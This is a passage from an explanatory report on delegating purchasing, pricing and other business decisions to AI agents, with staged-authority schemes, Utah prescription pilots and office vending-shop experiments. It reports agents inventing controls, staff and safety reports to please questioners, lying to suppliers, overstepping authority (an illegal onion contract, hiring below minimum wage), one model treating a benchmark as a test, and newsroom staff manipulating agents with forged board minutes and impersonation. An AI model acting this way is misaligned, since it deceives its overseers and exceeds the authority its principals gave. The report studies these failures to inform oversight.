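These gaps strengthen the case for human approval mainly where other people bear the losses and the company could not or would not compensate them. The accountability argument is much weaker when a solvent company risks only its own money, because its owners already have good reason to choose the right amount of checking.

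### Many handovers at once

The JURIST commentary recalls a thought experiment from a 1986 book by the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, in which a company replaces its workers with machines, hands its decisions to computers and buys back its own shares until it has no owners. Dan-Cohen argued that corporate law would not prevent this and that outsiders would hardly notice. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues consider what would happen if machines replaced people in much of the economy, as well as in culture and government.

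"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies serve people fairly well partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by striking, boycotting companies or voting for regulation. Economies also need human work, which gives people income to spend and leaves them making most of the decisions. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI replaces most human work, people will earn less in wages and have less power as consumers. If AI also makes companies' hiring and investment decisions and picks their suppliers, human preferences will have less influence on what the economy does.

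Handing decisions to AI agents could cause harm when many companies do it, even if no single handover does. A human buyer might drop a supplier that mistreats its workers, and a manager might keep a loyal employee through a bad quarter. The economy barely changes if one café hands such decisions to an agent, but if almost every company does, these choices will continue only where someone has written them into the agents' instructions, which always have gaps.

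Competition pushes companies to delegate decisions to AI, as Andon Labs also predicts. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies that profit from delegation can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which weakens political remedies just as they become more necessary. In the milder outcome, which they call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but lose influence over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, the extreme outcome, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

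Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount it spends without supervision, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing income from AI. But they expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies will have strong incentives to evade them and countries without them will gain an economic advantage. They also doubt that people could closely oversee AI work, given its speed, scale and complexity. Their case for keeping people in control is therefore stronger than their account of how to do it.

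The Alignment Forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes part of this argument, objecting that people will still own the capital after wages disappear. If AI systems earn nothing, all the income goes to human owners, and if they do earn something, governments can tax it. The post considers it more likely that a few people end up with most of the power. Its estimate, a guess in some very rough notes, is that the disempowerment of everyone, with AI systems that do what their users want, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. But even if a few people kept control, most would lose influence, so the objection only partly answers the worry.

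The same post argues that handing decisions to AI could be good for people, because humans are often selfish and incompetent and a well-aligned AI might serve their interests better. That is true if the AI is aligned well enough, and an owner would need some way to confirm this before the handover. The post also predicts that people will notice a gradual loss of influence and respond to it.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a similar objection from sociology. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and describe a society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Workers, voters and political movements have often changed how societies adopt technology. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect economic pressure to wear it down. Neither side can yet show how strong the resistance would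 be.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes legal entities called A-corps for AI agents, also relies on politics. It accepts that A-corps might come to control much of the economy, but argues that people will keep the power to vote, tax and regulate. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a government that depends on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes delegation from permanent disempowerment. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the objectives and take back the authority. They become permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and every realistic way of restoring it. The distinction is also useful for a single company, which can reverse a decision to hand purchasing to an agent while it still employs people who know the suppliers and the prices. Kulveit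 and colleagues expect companies to stop investing in such skills once they believe AI will take over the work, in some cases before it has done so. Such a company would keep the formal right to overrule its agent but might have nobody left who could do the job.

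## The case for granting authority in stages

Granting authority in stages lets a company expand or reduce an agent's authority based on the evidence. This approach works only while the company can still take that authority back.

A company rarely knows in advance whether its agent is good enough, but it may be able to find out cheaply with a small trial. Suppose a company thinks there is a 70% chance that an agent would save it $40,000 a year and a 30% chance that the agent would cost it $100,000 a year. Handing over all purchasing at once has an expected loss of $2,000 for the year. If the company instead gives the agent a tenth of its purchasing for three months, a bad agent costs it only $2,500. If the trial goes well, the company hands over the rest for the remaining nine months. This plan has an expected gain of about $21,000 for the year, less the cost of running the trial.

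This calculation assumes that three months is enough to tell a good agent from a bad one, which may be false if the agent's worst mistakes are rare. It also assumes that the company will act on a bad result. A manager who has already announced the savings or laid off the buyers may not want to.

### Autonomy as a design decision

Engineers graded autonomy long before there were language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlling undersea equipment, and cites the levels of driving automation as proof that regulation can be based on such a scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reviews a scale by Morris and colleagues in which higher levels of autonomy become possible as AI becomes more capable.

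Feng and colleagues imagine a user asking an agent for a report on the economic effects of generative AI. The agent's model and tools stay the same, but its authority depends on the user's role. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms while the user plans the work. When the user is an approver, the agent chooses the sources and data itself and stops only for things like a password or a final decision on format. When the user is an observer, the agent delivers a finished report, and the user's only control along the way is an emergency off switch.

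They think the approver level suits work with many low-stakes decisions. They expect the risks of the observer level to outweigh the benefits in most cases, but allow exceptions, such as work so complex that human intervention makes the result worse.

They also propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which a particular agent may operate. A developer would submit the agent and evidence that it stays at or below a given level to an outside body, such as a government institute, nonprofit or company. That body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. If the developer gave the agent a new tool or moved it to a new environment, the certificate would lapse until the developer renewed it.

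To find an agent's level, an evaluator would first have it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it fell short of a chosen success rate, the evaluator would repeat the tasks with a person giving approvals, then with a person giving advice, and so on until the agent reached that rate. The result is the least human involvement the agent needs to do the job.

Such a certificate limits how independently an agent acts but doesn't show that its decisions are good. Feng and colleagues note that an agent that can earn money alone and one that needs a single click of approval may pose similar risks. But their renewal rule is useful to any company running a trial. A good record is evidence about one model with certain tools in a certain setting. If the supplier replaces the model every few months, a company that needs a year of evidence will never finish collecting it, so it has to decide which changes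 are small enough for the old record to still count.

### From recommendations to audits

Staged plans usually start with an agent that only recommends. For example, a café manager keeps buying coffee beans while the agent records what it would have bought. The company learns where the two disagree and sometimes who was right, although it never sees how the agent's rejected purchases would have turned out. The manager should decide before looking at the agent's choice, since otherwise the manager will sometimes just defer to it. Little can go wrong at this stage beyond wasted time and the manager occasionally following bad advice. If its recommendations are poor, the agent stays at this stage.

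The agent then starts placing orders, and the manager must approve each one. This tests whether the agent can deal with a real supplier and correct a wrong invoice, which recommendations cannot test. Nothing but the manager's approval limits an order, so a mistake the manager misses can be of any size. The company should go back to recommendations if the manager starts refusing many more orders, or if an approved order turns out badly for a reason that was visible on the form. It should also worry if approvals begin to take two seconds each, because the manager may have stopped reading the orders, and a low refusal rate could then reflect that rather than a good agent.

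With a spending limit, the agent can buy without approval up to a fixed amount. The company can now see how the agent, without a person checking each purchase, deals with suppliers who would like to overcharge it. In principle, the limit also caps the company's losses, but only if it covers everything the agent commits to. A weekly limit, for example, would not have stopped the café's year-long coffee contract. The company has good reason to require prior approval again if the agent tries to split a large order into small ones or makes a serious error, meaning one that loses more than an amount the company set beforehand. The company may also need to lower the limit when conditions change, as Shajari recommends.

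Finally, the company lifts the limit for ordinary purchases and audits a sample of them. Most of the savings in managers' time come at this stage. The company also learns how often the agent errs over a long period and whether it is getting worse. But mistakes can accumulate before an audit finds one. If an agent places 200 orders a week, two of them are bad, and an auditor checks 20 at random, the audit has about a 19% chance of catching at least one bad order that week. On average, the company would wait about five weeks to catch one and accept about ten bad orders in that time. When the auditor finds a bad order, they should check every recent order of the same kind, and the company should require approval for that kind again until it knows the cause.

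An agent can be at different stages in different areas. It might restock the café under audit while it only recommends changes to the menu. Staffing fits the sequence least well, because a company can't limit the size of a dismissal the way it can cap a purchase at $300. It can let an agent arrange shifts before it lets the agent issue warnings, but a year of good schedules is little evidence that the agent would dismiss the right person.

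### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Regulators have used the same approach for decisions that could hurt people. In October 2026, Utah approved a system from Nolla Health that writes first-time acne prescriptions, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). An adult in Utah fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and within 10 to 15 minutes the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The system can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, and it cannot treat severe acne.

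For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before the patient receives it. The system then issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every one afterwards, until the pilot reaches 500 patients. After that, physicians review only a sample. Published accounts differ on the details. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company as saying that two physicians independently approve each early prescription, that later reviews happen at least weekly, and that the final sample is 10% each month plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes approval by one physician, daily reviews in the second stage and weekly checks of a sample in the third.

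The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the system must agree with physicians 95% of the time, cause no serious adverse events, and get the state's written approval. Nolla had already reported that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, so the agreement target requires no improvement. The first stage mainly tests whether agreement stays that high under the state's supervision and whether anyone gets hurt.

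According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a pilot that misses a benchmark does not advance, and the office may also end any pilot at any time. Every prescription is issued under a named physician's licence, and the company must have insurance or set aside its own funds for claims. Under the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla cannot use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm. So someone with a licence or money to lose is accountable for each decision, and a company testing its own purchasing agent would have to arrange that accountability itself.

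The state had earlier let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. At first, Doctronic could stop getting prior approval for renewals after 250 in total. The state changed this to 250 in each group of medications and removed two drugs from the list. A system that handles one kind of drug well may handle another badly, and a total can hide this if most cases are easy. Similarly, 250 good snack orders show very little about how a purchasing agent would choose an insurance policy.

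Legion Health's AI chatbot, which renews some psychiatric prescriptions, must meet a higher standard as it gains authority. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that it needs more than 98% agreement with clinicians over its first 250 requests, which they review before renewal, and 99% over the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. If it meets both thresholds, clinicians then review only a sample of requests.

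Introducing the Doctronic pilot in stages did not convince everyone in Utah that it was safe. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend it. The state refused, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good argument for the first phase, but it applies less to the later phases, for which the state was relying on evidence that the first phase would produce.

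That evidence consists largely of agreement rates. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reported that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's system as often as they agreed with each other. This is a sensible baseline because competent doctors sometimes choose different treatments. But agreement doesn't prove that the system is right, and a 95% agreement rate doesn't show whether the other 5% of cases are harmless differences of opinion or dangerous mistakes. Doctronic's pilot therefore also scores each disagreement for risk, and the slides describe the risks found so far as generally mild.

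Utah can waive its own rules for such trials, but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed federal review first.

### Driverless cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues three separate permits for self-driving cars. The first lets a company test its cars on public roads with a trained driver who can take over. The second allows testing with nobody at the wheel, provided the company can communicate with the car remotely and has given the police and emergency services a plan for dealing with it. The third, for deployment, lets the company offer its cars to the public outside a test. A company has to apply for each permit and doesn't advance automatically after a set time.

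Cruise, then owned by General Motors, shows how a regulator can return a company to an earlier stage. In October 2023, when Cruise had permits for all three stages, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the department suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for testing without a driver, but let it keep its permit for testing with a driver.

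The department also accused Cruise of misrepresenting information about the safety of its cars. Authority can be taken back only if someone finds out what happened, and the party being judged may control the records. An AI agent that keeps its own accounts creates the same problem, because the accounts may list purchases it never made, as they did at Fortune. A company would do better to judge an agent from bank statements and delivery notes than from the agent's own log.

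Both states are outside judges that can refuse approval. A company that gives its own agent more authority keeps the savings and also decides whether the evidence is good enough. An autonomy certificate from an independent body would partly fix this conflict of interest, but no law requires a shop to get one before letting its agent buy stock.

### Do reviewers really check?

Granting authority in stages relies on human review both to prevent losses in the early stages and to supply the evidence for moving to later ones. If reviewers approve whatever the agent proposes, a bad agent will cause losses and still be given more authority.

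In the best recent experiment on whether people refuse an agent's dangerous requests, most did not. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on 1,053 paid testers recruited by a research vendor. They worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which asked for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring, and approving the request did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

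A separate AI model that Anthropic had built to screen commands blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the model had let through. Together they would have caught 89.6%, so the human testers added almost nothing.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published these figures to explain why it was replacing human approval with automatic screening by default. The testers were also working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and a café owner spending her own money would probably read more carefully. Still, the commands were meant to be obvious, and the decline over a session matches what Brandwine describes at Amazon.

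Expertise only partly protects people against automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

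Automation bias could also inflate the agreement rates Utah relies on. A physician who sees the system's prescription before forming an opinion may agree partly because of the suggestion. Having two physicians review each case independently does not solve this if both see the same suggestion.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people and AI working together with each working alone. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better, and losses were most common in tasks that involved making decisions. Most of those AI systems were far weaker than today's agents, so the averages may no longer hold. Still,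 the pattern suggests that requiring human approval is most useful while the agent is worse than its approver, and that keeping the requirement for too long can make results worse.

People's behavior outside experiments is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that rose to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concluded that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong.

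That is an informal version of the staged approach, in which people grant the agent more freedom as they learn what it can do. Anthropic's later figures are less reassuring. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approved some commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. People may have written them because they trusted the agent or because the approval requests annoyed them. If a company sets out careful stages, its staff could still skip them by ticking "don't ask again".

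Watching an agent and interrupting it would also work less well for executive decisions, because custom orders and dismissals are much harder to undo than changes to code. Programmers can usually undo a bad change, and Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it studied were irreversible.

### Making review more reliable

People check some requests more carefully than others. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command, but they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but they show that people are reading the plans. This favours asking a manager about a few large decisions and letting the small ones through. Spending five minutes reviewing a $20,000 supplier contract is easier to justify, and to do well, than checking a milk order for the fiftieth time.

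Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential, and that a misaligned agent might gradually lead an inattentive user to approve risky ones. Fixed rules in the payment software avoid leaving the agent to choose which decisions need a person's approval. For example, the software could require approval for any new supplier, any contract longer than a month and any total commitment above $2,000.

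For small decisions, sampling lets a reviewer spend more time on each case. The sample should be random, so that neither the agent nor the reviewer can choose the easy cases. The company should also add every complaint and unusually large loss, as Nolla's plan does with side effects. Reviewers can also make their own choice before seeing the agent's. This is slower, but manageable for a sample of 20 orders, and it avoids the kind of suggestion that misled the radiologists.

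A company can test its reviewers by planting errors. Suppose it slips 50 bad orders into the approval queue over several months, with software that keeps them from reaching a supplier, and the manager catches ten, a catch rate of 20%. If the manager also stopped four genuine bad orders in that time, the agent probably proposed about 20, and 16 of them went through. Without the planted errors, the company would have seen only four mistakes and thought well of both the agent and the manager. The more closely the planted errors resemble genuine ones, the better the estimate. A manager who catches a Cybertruck priced at $1 may still miss a slightly overpriced contract with a bad cancellation clause.

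A second AI model can check every decision without becoming less reliable over time. Anthropic's screening model blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long the session went on. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent cannot make progress, the system automatically goes back to requiring the user to approve actions by hand. But when Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the screening model with synthetic examples of harmful behaviour, it missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had strengthened it.

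A command that deletes a database is easier to recognise as dangerous than a lease on the wrong shop. A second model is not necessarily strict, as Seymour Cash showed in the office shop. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

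## Purchasing and pricing in simulations and office shops

The fullest public records of AI agents buying goods and setting prices come from small office shops, where most mistakes cost tens or hundreds of dollars. The best known is Project Vend, which Anthropic and Andon Labs set up in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025.

### Project Vend's first month

The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Claudius, which then ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder. Andon Labs employees filled the shelves, and Claudius's instructions quoted an hourly fee for this work. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool could not send real emails. The first phase was therefore a much better test of how an agent treats customers than of how it deals with suppliers.

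The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run one. The steepest loss came after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others wanted one too. Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

Claudius also passed up easy profits. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online in the United States, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a can of Coke Zero beside a staff refrigerator that held the same drink for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price in response to high demand only once that month, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

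Most customers were Anthropic employees, and they soon found that Claudius would lower a price if they asked. They talked it into issuing discount codes, which other people then used to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. When someone questioned giving Anthropic employees a 25% discount in a shop where nearly every customer was one, Claudius accepted the objection and said it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. This is more worrying than the discounts for a company that relies on later audit, because finding a mistake is of little use if the agent repeats it.

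Some of Claudius's errors were unrelated to generosity. For a time it told customers to send payments to an invented account on the payment app Venmo. On March 31 it invented a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the cartoon Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after it noticed that the date was April 1 and decided that someone had altered it as a joke. Anthropic does not know why this happened. Claudius did not carry out its threat, but an agent with the power to cancel contracts might have dropped a good supplier because of a conversation it had invented.

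Claudius did some things well. It quickly found two sellers of Dutch goods when a customer wanted a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, followed a suggestion to take pre-orders for unusual items, and refused requests for harmful products. Anthropic thought better tools and instructions could fix many of the failures. It also argued that companies could adopt an imperfect AI manager as long as it was competitive with people at a lower cost in some cases.

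### Seven machines and no real profit

By the end of August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) reports more than 500 customers, six language models and over $14,000 in sales. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff regularly stepped in to help.

The most expensive episode began when an agent launched a "Happy Hour" and sold everything for $1. This promotion produced the $1 Cybertruck. A customer who saw nothing he wanted asked if he could buy credit for later, and the agent offered $50 of credit for $1. Another customer asked for a thousand of these, which came to $50,000 of credit for $1,000. The agent called this an incredible investment and let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he had just bought, so he got almost $49,000 of credit for nothing.

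Andon Labs describes the result as a direct loss of $49,000, though credit costs a shop money only when customers spend it. The agent later estimated that the goods it had promised across the whole promotion would cost about $493,000, against revenue of $40. It made this estimate only after someone asked whether the promotion was financially viable. It then wrote to Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders.

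A cap on the agent's payment card would not have prevented any of this, because the agent had only made promises and had not yet spent anything. A principal who wants to limit losses also has to limit what the agent can offer customers, for example with checkout software that blocks any credit issued for less than its face value.

Prior approval did stop another bad deal. The agents could see only the names of people who wrote to them on Slack, so pranksters created a profile identical to that of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out because a person still had to make the final purchase. Andon Labs wrote that it would keep a person in the loop for high-stakes actions until it was certain its models and controls could withstand such tricks. The company elsewhere calls the safety of humans in the loop a mirage, so this is a notable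 concession, at least about the agents of 2025.

The report also describes agents that invented controls. One, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, said it used a script that filled an Amazon shopping cart and then paused so that a person could click the final button. No such script existed, but when asked for details, the agent made up a name for it and a list of inputs. Another agent, running on the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, told Petersson that a pricing team reviewed every price change. When he asked who was on the team, it gave him four made-up names. The same model also made up a monthly safety inspection report.

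Andon Labs thinks most of its agents' false statements came from forgetting or failing to check, but it considers these cases closer to deliberate deception. It says that in practically all of them the agent was trying to please whoever was asking. Either way, an auditor cannot learn how an agent sets prices by asking it. Andon Labs found that reminders about the profit goal, from its staff or from well-meaning customers, helped keep agents on track, but a business that relies on customers for these reminders still needs supervision.

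### Project Vend's second phase

Anthropic and Andon Labs then tried to fix what had gone wrong. They moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. They showed it what it had paid for its stock and gave it a database of customers, suppliers and orders, a web browser for comparing prices, and reminders. They also gave it a tool for creating payment links, so it could collect a customer's money before ordering the goods. The business also grew, with a second machine in San Francisco and new ones in New York and London.

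In December 2025 Anthropic reported that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, and that Claudius had become reliable at finding goods, pricing them above cost and completing sales with honest customers. The business was still small. Seymour Cash, the agent that served as chief executive, reported in one message that revenue was about $2,650 against a quarterly target of $15,000. Anthropic also said the shop could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

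Seymour's arrival as chief executive halved the number of free items and cut discounts sharply, but refunds and store credit rose. This may have left the shop worse off, since a customer who gets 20% off a $10 item still pays $8, while a full refund returns the whole $10. Seymour and Claudius also spent some nights sending each other messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money despite Seymour's management.

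Anthropic gives more credit to procedure. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to research the price and delivery time before answering. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic compares this to bureaucracy, which saves employees from relearning each lesson. If an agent forgets its own policies within days, a checklist that somebody else keeps in front of it probably helps it even more than it would help a person.

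Anthropic also thinks it helped to have a separate agent, Clothius, sell custom clothing and other branded goods so that Claudius could concentrate on food and drink. Many of Clothius's products made a decent profit, even some tungsten cubes, which became much easier to sell profitably once Andon Labs bought a laser machine to engrave them itself. Unwise discounts became less common because the instructions were better and employees had begun to tire of haggling. Anthropic introduced its changes over the same months, so nobody can say how much of the improvement each one caused.

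The second phase also brought Claudius close to breaking the law. An engineer proposed a contract to lock in a price for onions in January. Under Seymour's version, the engineer would buy 400 pounds of onions himself, and he and the shop would settle the difference between the market price and 65 cents a pound. The Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans this kind of bet on onion prices. Claudius and Seymour were ready to go ahead when another employee told them about the law. The contract was worth $260, so a $300 spending limit would not have blocked it.

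In another case, an employee reported that people were taking goods without paying. Claudius asked the employee to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It dropped the plan when a colleague explained that it had no authority to hire anyone. Claudius also accepted an unsupported claim about a staff vote on what to call the chief executive agent, and announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected to run the business. The people overseeing the project had to take back control.

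In the onion and security cases, the agent was stopped because a colleague happened to be reading the conversation and know better. A company could not count on that if most of the agent's messages went to suppliers and nobody else read them. Anthropic concluded that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" remained wide, and that the agents still needed a great deal of human support.

### The Wall Street Journal's machine

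Anthropic's employees had grown used to Claudius, so the company looked for new people to attack it. In November 2025 it lent both versions of the agent to the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal for about three weeks. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025), republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, describes the trial. The machine was a cabinet with a refrigerator attached. It had no locks or sensors, so Stern stocked it and recorded its contents herself.

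The first version again used Claude Sonnet 3.7. It followed its rules while only a handful of people could write to it on Slack. Then Stern let in nearly 70 journalists. One reporter spent more than 140 messages convincing the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, after which it announced a day when everything would be free. A colleague then told it that it was violating a company rule, which he had made up, and that it had to stop charging, so it set every price to zero.

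Around the same time, people talked the agent into approving the purchase of a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes". It also approved buying bottles of wine and a live fish, and it gave all of these items away. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt, though the newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

After a week Anthropic switched to the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash in charge. For a while it rejected requests for lower prices. Then the reporter with the Soviet story came back with forged documents stating that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose purpose included fun for the Journal's staff, and that its board had suspended Seymour's power of approval and all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who accepted it after the two discussed it, and everything was free again.

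The second version was harder to fool, since it took forged board minutes rather than a made-up rule. But Seymour could add little protection, because anyone who could persuade Claudius could persuade Seymour in the same way. Forged minutes would have had no effect on software that blocked sales below cost, which is the practical reason for Shazal and Koen's advice to enforce limits in code.

The newsroom was an unusually hard test because reporters question people for a living, bore none of the losses, and were trying to break the agent. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, called them the most eloquent attackers he had seen. He also said the model had fewer safeguards than the models Anthropic's ordinary customers use. Most shoppers would not forge board minutes to get a free snack, but some people would for a large order, and an agent that buys or sells for a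 company will encounter them.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have given way because its context window filled up and made it lose track of its goals. An earlier paper, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), gives some reason to doubt this. It found no clear correlation between when agents failed in a simulated vending business and when their context windows filled up. However, those agents mostly failed without anyone attacking them, so the newsroom's agent may have had a different problem.

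### A simulated year of business

Vending-Bench is a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. In the original version, from February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot what they had ordered, or fell into loops of irrelevant text from which they rarely recovered.

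Andon Labs later built *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version that draws on the company's experience with real machines. The agent starts with $500 and one simulated vending machine in San Francisco, and its score is the money in its account after a simulated year. It searches for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, moves deliveries from storage into the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and an agent that fails to pay for more than ten days in a row goes bankrupt.

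Some suppliers try to cheat by quoting unreasonable prices, or by offering one thing and delivering another. Honest suppliers still bargain for as much as they can get. Deliveries arrive late, a trusted supplier may go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, and the leaderboard averages five runs for each model.

In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,514.70. By mid-November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it with $16,484.21, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a short report from a Chinese technology outlet. The gap of about $970 is smaller than the $1,074 margin Andon Labs gives for Astra's average, so the order of the top two is uncertain. The table compares several recent models' results with the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a good strategy could earn.

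| Model | Average balance after a simulated year | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

The $63,000 is only the designers' estimate. The research group Epoch AI reads too much into it by describing it as what a strong human strategy could reach and saying that even the top models capture only a small fraction of skilled human performance.

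The designers can make such an estimate because equations determine the simulated sales. If they assume a set of products, the prices an agent could negotiate and how well it keeps the machine stocked, they can work out roughly what it would earn in a year. When they released the benchmark, they judged that a good performance could easily earn ten times as much as the best models of the time. Perfect play has no upper limit, because other language models play the suppliers and a perfect player could in theory trick them into handing over very valuable goods for nothing.

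The $63,000 figure therefore suggests that the best agents could still earn much more, but it is not a human baseline. A typical shop manager might earn $40,000 in the simulation, or might earn $8,000, which would mean the best agents are already well ahead.

Scores have risen quickly. Grok's best score rose from $35 with Grok 4.3 to $10,537 with Grok 4.7. Andon Labs fitted a straight line to the successive record scores and found a rise of $822 a month. But newer models don't always score higher. Claude Opus 5.5 earned about $1,900 less than Opus 5, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). A company that switches models should therefore repeat its tests.

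A model's price is also a poor guide to its performance. A simulated year with GPT-6 Astra costs $810 in fees to the model's provider, while GPT-6 Sol costs $104 and earns 93% as much. After those fees, Astra earns only about $380 more. GPT-6 Sol and the two other models in the same test also lied to suppliers, so a high balance does not show that an agent earned the money in a way its principal would accept.

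According to Andon Labs, the most successful models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get their goods cheaply, by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers. Claude Fable 5.2, which came twelfth, placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. It also bargained weakly, paying about 40% more than necessary for the same goods.

Fable 5.2 also identified the simulation as a test. It recalled from the original Vending-Bench paper that each product had a reference price and a set sensitivity to price changes. When a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained, it treated the event as a possible trap. Andon Labs thinks this made it reluctant to take risks, but that caution explains only part of its low score. In a real shop, it might order more boldly, but it might also behave worse if expecting to be watched had kept it careful.

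The simulation can run the same year repeatedly with a different model each time, which no office shop can do. But it leaves out most of what went wrong in the offices. Simulated customers forge board minutes or propose an illegal onion contract only if the designers have thought to include it. Anthropic gave this limitation as part of its reason for opening a real shop.

### When agents bargain for both sides

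In Project Deal, Anthropic's office marketplace of December 2025, agents dealt with each other rather than with people, as in the office shops. Claude first interviewed 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The agents then spent a week posting offers and haggling on Slack without going back to the employees for approval. The employees later met to exchange the goods.

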